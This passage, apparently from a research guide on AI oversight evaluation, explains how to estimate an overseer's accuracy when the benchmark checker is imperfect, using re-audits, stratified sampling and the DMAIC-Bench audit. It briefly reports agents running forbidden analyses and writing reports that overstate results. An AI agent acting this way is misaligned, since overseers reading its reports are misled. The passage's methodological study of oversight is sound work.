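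The distortion is larger for the patients who have the disease. The new test detects 44 of these 51 patients, or 86.3%, but in the revised table it appears to detect 45 of 46, or 97.8%. Six of the seven patients the new test missed are not among the 46 because the comparison test missed them too.

FDA also points out that even a coin flip in place of the reference would improve the apparent agreement. Re-checking only the disputes can turn disagreements into agreements, but never the reverse. If a coin decided the disputes in the earlier example, A would score 87% and B 93%, both higher than with a perfect expert. A rise in an overseer's score after review is therefore no evidence that the experts judged well.

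Some researchers might hope to estimate the joint errors instead of looking for them. If the overseer's mistakes and the checker's were unrelated, the four groups would satisfy

$$R \times J = O \times C$$

and the disputes would be enough to work out *J*. For A this gives the correct answer of 20. For B it gives about three, when the true number is 80, and B's own results contain no sign that anything is wrong. More elaborate statistical models have the same weakness. FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and still produce very different estimates of accuracy.

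The advice has changed little. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed methods for evaluating tests without a perfect reference and reported that discrepancy analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. Some researchers have modified it by also retesting some of the patients on whom the tests agree. The review calls for more research into whether these versions reduce the bias enough. The FDA says more definitely that an unbiased estimate requires retesting at least some of the agreed cases as well, using a true reference standard. It advises researchers who retest only the disputed cases to publish the original table and show the retest results separately.

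In *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19*, Nicholson, Turner and colleagues (2023) re-checked cases where a rapid test disagreed with the PCR reference. They looked at antibody tests, further PCR results, and hospital and death records, but left their main estimates unrevised. They had such information for 14 participants, and for 12 of them it generally supported the original PCR result. An experimenter who reviews an overseer's disputes with a benchmark checker may likewise find that the checker was usually right.

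Practice still varies. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports an investigation of discrepant results but doesn't use it to recalculate the test's performance. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* instead describes further testing of 62 discrepant results, 34 of which remained unresolved, and then reports that agreement on positive results had "improved to 95.3%", though some improvement was almost inevitable.

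### The unreviewed labels in the computer-use audit

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* produced its own labels with a related procedure, using two model judges instead of an overseer and a checker. People reviewed all 74 episodes on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 of the 76 on which they agreed, sampled across benchmarks and verdicts. The auditors kept the models' shared label for the other 46 because people had reviewed every disagreement. That review is a good reason to trust the labels on the 74, but it is not evidence that the models were right about the 46.

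The 30 sampled episodes could have settled this, but the audit doesn't report how many of the models' shared verdicts the human groups overturned in them. Its agreement figures do show that each human group disagreed with each model on at least 19 verdicts across the 104 episodes people reviewed. The models disagreed with each other about the verdict on only 11 episodes, so each group must have rejected at least eight shared verdicts. Similar arithmetic shows that both groups rejected the shared verdict on at least four of the same episodes.

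Those rejections may all have been on episodes where the models disagreed about the cause of failure, which were probably harder to judge. Even if people overturned none of the 30, the sample is small enough that up to about six of the 46 labels could be wrong. If they overturned three, we should expect about five of the 46 to be wrong.

This uncertainty has little effect on the audit's main finding. Six more wrong fail verdicts would raise its overall rate by four percentage points, which is within its published confidence interval. Any correction would probably raise the rate, because on the commonly reviewed episodes neither model marked more verdicts as wrong than either human group did.

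The labels would be much less suitable for measuring how well either model oversees agents. Both models would automatically be scored as correct on the 46 episodes, nearly a third of the total. Their votes probably influenced some of the reviewed labels too. The audit settled disagreements by majority vote, and on the 15 episodes where the two human groups disagreed, a majority required the models' votes.

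### Disputes between two overseers

Reviewing disputes is much more useful for comparing two judges than for measuring the accuracy of one. In the example of 1,000 episodes, experts would find that A was right in 80 of its disputes with the checker and the checker was right in 180. That is a difference of 100 episodes, so A is ten percentage points less accurate than the checker. The counts for B are 20 and 120, which give the same difference. Both results are correct, even though the numbers of joint errors are very different, because a joint error lowers the true accuracy of both judges equally.

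The FDA makes a more cautious claim, that resolving disputes with a perfect reference can show which test is right more often but not how much more often. For the cases tested, though, the difference in the number of correct results is known. In the FDA's own example, the new test is right on seven more patients than the comparison test. The disputes don't show how large that advantage is relative to the tests' total errors. They reveal one error by the new test and eight by the comparison test, but the true numbers are eight and 15. The result also may not hold for a group of patients with a different share of infections.

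An experimenter can apply the same reasoning to two overseers and send experts the episodes on which the overseers disagree, whatever the checker's verdict. Unlike a review of each overseer's disputes with the checker, this leaves out episodes where both overseers contradict the checker, even though the checker may well be wrong there. The comparison doesn't need those episodes, because the overseers gave the same verdict on them.

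If the experimenter instead reviews each overseer's disputes with the checker, the result depends on how the experimenter uses the corrections. Suppose the checker is wrong about an episode, and B agrees with it but A does not. An expert will review the episode because A disputed it, and will correct the label. B should then lose the point it got for agreeing with the checker, but it will keep that point if the experimenter applies each correction only to the overseer that raised the dispute.

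| How the experimenter scores A and B | Overseer A | Overseer B | B's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 80% | 80% | none |
| Checker's verdicts | 74% | 86% | 12 points |
| Each overseer's own disputes corrected | 82% | 88% | 6 points |
| All corrections applied to both | 80% to 82% | same as A | none |

When overseers A and B are compared on the same episodes, correcting each one's score using only its own disputes with the checker always halves the distortion in the comparison. Applying every correction to both scores removes the distortion if the expert makes no mistakes, because the only labels still wrong are those on which A, B and the checker all made the same mistake, and these raise both scores equally. Li and colleagues shared corrections between judges in this way when they relabelled HaluEval answers, so their comparison of the two judges is more reliable than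 either judge's corrected accuracy.

This matters most when A is an overseer without help and B is the same overseer with help. If the help only made the overseer's mistakes more like the checker's, the overseer's accuracy would appear to improve by 12 points when scored against the checker's verdicts, and still by six points after separate reviews.

Reviewing only the episodes on which the overseers disagree also saves time. In the earlier example, two overseers disagreed on 40 of 400 episodes. At 43 minutes per episode, reviewing those 40 would take about 29 hours, compared with 287 hours for all 400. The review would establish A's lead of 12 episodes, or three percentage points, though sampling error would still limit what that lead implies about new episodes.

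The review would not show whether A was right 93% of the time and B 90%, or 63% and 60%. A developer deciding whether to rely on either overseer needs to know which. The experts could count how many more failures A caught than B, but not what share of all failures either caught, because they would not have counted the failures that both caught or both missed. Adding a third overseer to the comparison would require more reviewing, because it would also disagree with A and B on episodes that no expert had read.

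Experts are likely to make more mistakes on these episodes than on randomly chosen ones, since at least one overseer has already got each of them wrong. If an expert is wrong on 15% of the disputes, whichever overseer was right, A's lead of 12 episodes shrinks on average to about eight. It is also harder to hide the verdicts from the expert, because an expert who knows that every episode is disputed can work out one overseer's verdict from the other's. The experimenter should hide both verdicts, and can mix in some episodes on which the overseers agreed, so that the expert can't assume an episode was disputed.

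## Re-auditing random and stratified samples

To find joint errors, experts have to read some of the episodes on which the overseer and the checker agree, but a random sample is enough. Survey statisticians call this design *two-phase sampling*. In the first phase, every episode gets the checker's verdict, which takes little effort to obtain. In the second, a random subset also gets an expert's verdict, which takes much more. If the experimenter first sorts the episodes into groups and draws from each group with a known probability, the second phase is a *stratified re-audit*.

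### The estimate and when it is unbiased

Let π*ᵢ* be the probability that episode *i* goes to an expert, and *S* the set of episodes that the random draw selects. As before, *o* is the overseer's verdict, *y* the checker's and *t* the true outcome, which the expert supplies for the episodes in *S*. The overseer's estimated accuracy is

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[o_i=y_i] \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\mathbb{1}[o_i=t_i]-\mathbb{1}[o_i=y_i]}{\pi_i}$$

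The first term is the overseer's rate of agreement with the checker, and the second corrects that rate for the checker's errors. A reviewed episode contributes +1 to the correction if the overseer was right and the checker wrong, −1 if both were wrong, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π*ᵢ*, the episode's chance of review, makes each reviewed episode also represent similar unreviewed ones, so an episode with a one-in-ten chance of review counts ten times.

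The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true accuracy on average over all the possible draws, under three conditions:

1. Every episode has a known chance of review, and that chance is above zero.
2. Chance alone decides which episodes the experts read. Nobody swaps a long episode for a shorter one or abandons a confusing one.
3. The expert's verdict is the true outcome.

An episode with a one-in-ten chance of review is included in the correction in a tenth of the samples and counts ten times when it is, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased regardless of how good the checker is or whether its errors resemble the overseer's, though a poor checker makes it noisier.

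The formula is an instance of *prediction-powered inference*, a framework from 2023 for combining many predictions with a few trusted labels. It averages the predictions over the whole set, then adds their average error on the labelled sample. Here the checker's verdict implies a prediction of whether the overseer was right. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the principle to methods that survey statisticians developed in the 1980s and 1990s.

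### Agreed episodes need a chance of review

Experimenters may reasonably want experts to spend more time on disputes, where at least one verdict must be wrong. The first condition permits this, but it rules out reviewing only disputes. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, state the same rule for a related problem, in which two people label each item in a sample and an expert then decides some of the items. The expert may review a larger share of the items the two people disagree on, but the items they agree on must also have a nonzero chance of review. Otherwise nobody can find the errors in the items that seem easy.

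Chew and Williams tested several estimates on simulated data with 50,000 items, a tenth of which had two human labels. Some items were harder for everyone, so the two people often made the same mistake. When the researchers treated the human majority label as the truth, their 95% intervals contained the correct answer in none of the 1,000 runs of each scenario. When they corrected the human labels with a random set of expert decisions, the intervals contained it 94% to 96% of the time.

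Their design could also make an oversight audit cheaper. Trained annotators would review a few hundred episodes, and experts would re-check a random subset. A statistical model would predict the experts' verdicts from the annotators' labels, and the experts' actual verdicts would correct those predictions, as they correct the checker above. In the simulations and in a test on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert decisions alone. It barely helped in the scenario where the human labels were very unreliable and expert decisions were scarce.

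An item's chance of review can satisfy the rule and still be too small. In the same scenario, some items had only about a 2% chance of reaching the expert, so each one the expert reviewed was counted as about 45 items. An estimate that used these weights without the model's predictions gave absurd results in two of 200 runs.

When Chew and Williams simulated experts who were wrong on 5% of items, and more often on one kind of item than another, the share of intervals that contained the correct answer fell from 94% to 78%. No choice of sampling probabilities can correct for this, because the design treats the expert's verdict as the truth.

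### A worked example with 150 reviews

Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 episodes and the experimenter has the resources for 150 expert reviews. Sun and colleagues' reviewers needed 43 minutes per episode. At that rate, 150 reviews would take about 108 hours, compared with 717 for the whole set. The experimenter sorts the episodes into three groups: those where the overseer and checker disagree, those where they agree on a task that agents rarely complete, and those where they agree on any other task.

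| Group | Episodes | Reviewed | Chance of review | Experts' findings | Estimated number the overseer got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 140 | 70 | 50% | Overseer right on 20 | 40 |
| Agreed, hard | 160 | 50 | 31% | 10 joint errors | 128 |
| Agreed, routine | 700 | 30 | 4.3% | No errors | 700 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | | | 868 |

The overseer agrees with the checker on 860 episodes, so its uncorrected score is 86.0%. Each of the 20 disputes the overseer won counts twice, which adds 40 episodes. Each of the ten joint errors counts 3.2 times, which removes 32. The corrected estimate is therefore 86.8%.

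If the experts had reviewed only disputes and found the overseer right at the same rate, the estimate would have been 90.0%. Ignoring the weights would cause a larger error. The overseer was right on 90 of the 150 episodes that experts read, but 60% would be a very misleading estimate of its accuracy because the experimenter chose to review the groups where mistakes were likely.

To find the uncertainty, let *N*ₕ be the number of episodes in group *h*, *n*ₕ the number reviewed, and *S*ₕ the standard deviation of the outcomes (one for a correct overseer verdict, zero for a wrong one) in that group. The variance of the estimate is

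$$\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{n}\right)^2 S_h^2\left(\frac{1}{n_h}-\frac{1}{N_h}\right)$$

With the audit's results, this formula gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 85.0% to 88.6%. That interval is much too narrow. All 30 routine reviews had the same result, so the formula adds no uncertainty for the routine group, even though experts haven't read 670 of its episodes.

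If 10% of the routine episodes were joint errors, 30 reviews would still find none about 4% of the time. The audit therefore can't confidently exclude an error rate of nearly 10% in this group, or about 70 episodes, which would lower the overseer's accuracy to 79.8%. A rate of 3%, or 21 episodes, would go unnoticed about 40% of the time. (A useful shortcut is that after *n* reviews without an error, the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*.)

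The estimate could also easily have been lower. A single joint error among the 30 would have counted 23 times and reduced the estimate to 84.5%. If experts mistakenly reported an error in 5% of routine episodes, the estimate would fall by 3.5 points on average, even if the overseer had judged every episode correctly. The few reviews in this group count heavily, so it is worth having two experts read each one.

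### How to divide the reviews among the groups

The allocation that minimises the variance for a fixed total of *L* reviews bears the name of the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

$$n_h = L\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_j N_j S_j}$$

A group should get more reviews if it is larger or if its outcomes vary more. If the overseer is right with probability *p* in a group, *S*ₕ is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which falls slowly as errors become rare. It is 0.45 for the disputed group, where the overseer is right 29% of the time, and still 0.17 for a group with a 3% error rate. If the experimenter expects that rate in the routine group, multiplying *S*ₕ by group size gives about 63 for the 140 disputed episodes and 119 for the 700 routine ones, so the routine group should get nearly twice as many reviews.

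The next table compares five ways to allocate 150 reviews across the same 1,000 episodes. The last two columns show the true standard error, in percentage points, if the routine group's joint error rate is 0% and if it is 3%.

| Design | Reviews (disputed, hard, routine) | No routine errors | 3% routine errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all episodes, expert verdicts only | Left to chance | 2.5 | 2.7 |
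| Random draw from all episodes, used to correct the checker-based score | Left to chance | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Groups, reviews in proportion to size | 21, 24, 105 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Groups, as in the worked example | 70, 50, 30 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Groups, Neyman allocation assuming 3% routine errors | 38, 39, 73 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The worked example's design is the best of the five if the routine group contains no errors. If 3% of that group are joint errors, the design is no better than drawing 150 episodes from the whole set, and the routine group accounts for about 84% of the design's variance. The Neyman allocation is slightly less precise in the first case but better in the second. It also puts a tighter limit on the rate of undetected errors, since 73 reviews that find no errors rule out rates above about 4%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 240 such reviews.

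The experimenter has to guess *S*ₕ before the experts have read anything. Using the worked example's results to plan the next audit would be a mistake, because a group with no observed errors has an estimated *S*ₕ of zero, and the formula would give it no reviews.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much harm a bad guess can do. They took datasets in which people had already judged every response, hid the judgements, and tested how well different sampling plans recovered the full average from a limited number of them. One dataset had 19 systems, each with 1,000 answers that an automatic scorer had rated for whether the cited evidence supported them. They sorted each system's answers into ten groups by score, then compared allocating reviews in proportion to group size with an approximate Neyman allocation that used the scorer's confidence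 to estimate variability.

The confidence-based allocation reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, in one case by half. In the worst case it increased the error by 72%. That system's highest-scoring group had scores of almost one, which implied that nearly all its answers were good, so the allocation cut the group's reviews from 25 to five. People had approved only 77% of those answers. An experimenter who neglects the routine group because the overseer and checker agree there would make the same kind of mistake.

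Running a pilot first helped inconsistently. Quotas based partly on pilot labels and partly on the scores gave lower error than quotas based on the scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight tests on other datasets. Pooling the pilot labels with the later ones also made the usual 95% intervals too narrow, so they contained the correct answer only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling, which requires no guess about variability.

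They also found that grouping by score and correcting with the score largely reduce the same error. On their preference datasets, a fitted correction reduced the squared error by 5% to 38% without score groups. With ten groups, the same correction made the error slightly larger, because grouping had left little to correct and each group had few labels for fitting the correction.

In the worked example, the overlap is complete. The checker-based score is zero for every disputed episode and one for every agreed one, so it doesn't vary within a group. Weighting each group's audited accuracy by its size gives the same 86.8% with no correction term, because the checker's verdicts already define the groups. A correction can still add something if the groups mix disputed and agreed episodes, and *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines the two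 methods for that purpose.

### An audit that shrank a gap from 73 points to 25

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) shows what a small stratified audit can reveal. The benchmark gives agents factory data to analyse in stages, and a check on the data at each stage determines whether the agent may continue. For example, if a measuring gauge is too imprecise, the agent should stop or change course, because any later analysis would rest on bad measurements. Peng and colleagues call a decision "GO" when the check permits the next step and "NO-GO" when it doesn't.

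The automatic scorer reads the agent's log and marks a NO-GO decision wrong if the agent ran any forbidden analysis, even if its report never used the result. Under this rule, 13 models were right on 92% of GO decisions and 19% of the matching NO-GO decisions.

Three certified quality-improvement experts then reviewed 60 decisions without knowing which agent had made them. Forty were NO-GO decisions from a pool of 566. Peng and colleagues grouped the pool by the kind of check that had failed and by the scorer's verdict, sampled from nearly every group, and weighted each sampled decision by the number of decisions it represented, which ranged from 9 to 16. The other 20 were unweighted GO decisions at the same points in the same projects.

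| Criterion, applied to the same 60 decisions | GO correct | NO-GO correct | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer: any forbidden computation is an error | 90% | 17% | 73 points (42 to 96) |
| Scorer, excusing errors that experts found acceptable | 100% | 55% | 45 points (29 to 59) |
| Experts' own judgement of the decision | 75% | 50% | 25 points (6 to 42) |

Corrections in both directions narrowed the gap. Of the 32 audited NO-GO decisions that the scorer had marked wrong, experts found 15 whose reports had either withheld the invalid result or used a valid alternative. Six GO reports, however, claimed too much even though the agent had taken the correct steps.

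The scorer and the experts disagree partly because the scorer judged what the agent computed, while the experts judged what its report claimed. Peng and colleagues treat these as separate outcomes. The experts also mostly agreed with the benchmark about when an agent should stop, accepting 39 of the 40 NO-GO decisions and 16 of the 20 GO decisions. But as a measure of whether agents mislead the people who read their reports, the scorer's verdicts greatly exaggerate the difference between NO-GO and GO decisions. The experts' estimate of that difference is also rough, since it could be anywhere from 6 to 42 points.

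The audit also tested whether agreement between automatic judges could replace some of the expert review. Three language models judged the same 60 records. They were unanimous on 34, but their verdict contradicted the experts' on about one in eight of those. Peng and colleagues conclude that unanimous verdicts are good enough for sorting cases but not for estimating an overall rate, which supports keeping episodes in the sample even when the judges agree on them.

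### Correcting with an assumed error rate

Instead of auditing the current episodes, an experimenter might take the checker's error rates from elsewhere and adjust the results. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the formulas for medical tests. In the terms used here, let *u* be the share of real failures that the checker fails and *v* the share of real successes that it passes. If the checker fails *F* of *n* episodes, the number of real failures is

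$$\frac{F - n(1-v)}{u+v-1}$$

Similar formulas then correct the share of failures an overseer catches and the share of successes it accepts. In Sherwin's example, an imperfect reference test classifies 50 of 110 patients as ill. Measured against it, a new test seems to detect 76% of ill patients and clear 80% of healthy ones. If the reference test detects 90% of real illness and clears 85% of healthy patients, the new test's corrected figures are 91% and 86%.

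The answer depends heavily on the assumed rates. Sherwin repeats the calculation with a reference that detects 75% and clears 90%, and reports that the new test then detects 85% and clears 100%. The formula actually gives an impossible 101.5% where Sherwin reports 100%. An impossible result shows that the assumed rates don't fit the data, but most wrong assumptions give results that look reasonable.

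The formulas also assume that the test and the reference make their mistakes independently. In the worked example of 1,000 episodes, the audit implies that the checker was wrong on 72, or 7.2%. Applying the simple correction for independent errors to the measured 86.0% gives

$$\frac{0.860-0.072}{1-2\times 0.072} \approx 92.1\%$$

The audit's own estimate was 86.8%. This calculation uses the audit's error rate, so a bad guess about that rate doesn't explain the difference. If errors were independent, we would expect about six joint errors, but the audit's results imply 32, so the correction counts many of the overseer's wrong verdicts as correct.

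Even when errors are independent, a single error rate can mislead if the checker's accuracy differs between the groups being compared. Suppose an overseer directs an agent with two kinds of help and is truly right 80% of the time with each. The kind of help changes what the agent does, so the checker is wrong on 5% of episodes in one condition and 15% in the other. The measured accuracies are then 77% and 71%. Correcting both with the average error rate of 10% gives 83.8% and 76.3%, which widens the false gap from 6 points to 7.5.

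Separate error rates for each condition would remove this gap, but estimating them requires auditing each condition. If no audit is possible, the experimenter can at least repeat the correction over a plausible range of error rates and report whether the conclusion still holds.

### Partial verdicts from specialists

Sometimes no single expert can tell whether an answer is right, but a specialist can rule out one possibility. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's problem isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to use such partial verdicts.

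Their method applies to questions with *K* possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field. For each question, the experimenter picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" gives the full answer. A "no" rules out one option. If *q* is the share of these "no" cases in which the system under test had avoided the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

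$$(K-1)\,q-(K-2)$$

The formula works because a wrong answer has one chance in *K* − 1 of being the option the specialist ruled out. With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 85%. At that accuracy, about 3.4 partial verdicts give the same precision as one full label.

Yin and colleagues combine estimates from full labels and partial verdicts, giving more weight to the less variable estimate. On a set of medical abstracts, this reduced the typical error from 0.96 percentage points with full labels alone to 0.73. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries, it helped much less in relative terms, reducing the error from 7.1 points to 6.5. They created all the partial verdicts from known answers, so the experiments don't show how reliable real specialists would be.

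The method is relevant when an overseer has to say where an agent went wrong, but it doesn't help with a plain pass-or-fail verdict, because ruling out one of two options settles the question. Yin and colleagues suggest using it for debugging, where each engineer can confirm only that the fault isn't in their own component. An oversight experiment could score overseers in this way on naming the faulty component, provided that each failure has exactly one cause.

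The formula requires the specialist to be chosen at random. But with only one overseer to score, it would be more efficient to ask the specialist responsible for the component the overseer named, since that answer settles whether the overseer was right. The advantage of choosing at random is that the same partial verdicts can be used to score any number of overseers.

### What to fix before the experts start

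The experimenter should define the groups using only information that exists before the review, such as the overseer's and checker's verdicts, the agent, the type of checker and the task's pass rate. If the experiment compares two overseers, it makes sense to group episodes by the combination of both overseers' verdicts and the checker's, so that each expert review helps to score both overseers. The experimenter should also avoid using too many groups. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, 100 labels had to cover 40 groups, 30 of which received only two each, and halving the number of score groups gave a more accurate result.

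The experimenter should also set each group's probability of review, save it with the data and draw the sample using a recorded random seed. Every group needs a minimum number of reviews, however safe it looks. In the DMAIC-Bench audit, one group contained a single decision that was not eligible for review. Omitting one decision of 566 hardly matters, but omitting the routine group in the worked example would have left 70% of the overseer's verdicts unchecked and assumed to be right.

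Blinding is easier than in a review of disputes alone, because 80 of the 150 reviewed episodes in the worked example are undisputed. The experimenter should shuffle the groups together and hide both the group labels and the verdicts.

Episodes of the same task often share the same faulty checker, so they don't provide independent evidence. If the 30 routine reviews covered 30 different tasks, finding no errors would exclude an error rate above about 10%. If they covered five episodes from each of six tasks, and each task's episodes were either all joint errors or all sound, they would amount to six observations and exclude only rates above about 39%. The experimenter should therefore spread the reviews over as many tasks as possible. One way is to draw the tasks first and then draw one episode from each. An episode's chance of review is then the probability that its task is drawn multiplied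 by the probability that the episode is drawn from that task.

The analysis also has to account for episodes that share a task, usually by resampling whole tasks instead of single episodes when calculating intervals. Peng and colleagues resampled their 12 industrial projects this way and then checked the method by simulation. With so few projects, their 95% intervals contained the true value only about 91% of the time. Intervals based on the *t* distribution contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

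Finally, the experimenter needs a rule for episodes that the experts find unclear. Dropping them breaks the second condition, because the remaining reviews are no longer a random sample. If the experiment uses the third label recommended earlier, "unclear" counts as a verdict and keeps its weight. If the overseers could answer only pass or fail, the experimenter can calculate the estimate twice, once counting the overseer as right on every unclear episode and once as wrong. In the worked example, one unclear episode in the disputed group would separate the two results by 0.2 percentage points, and one in the routine group by 2.3.
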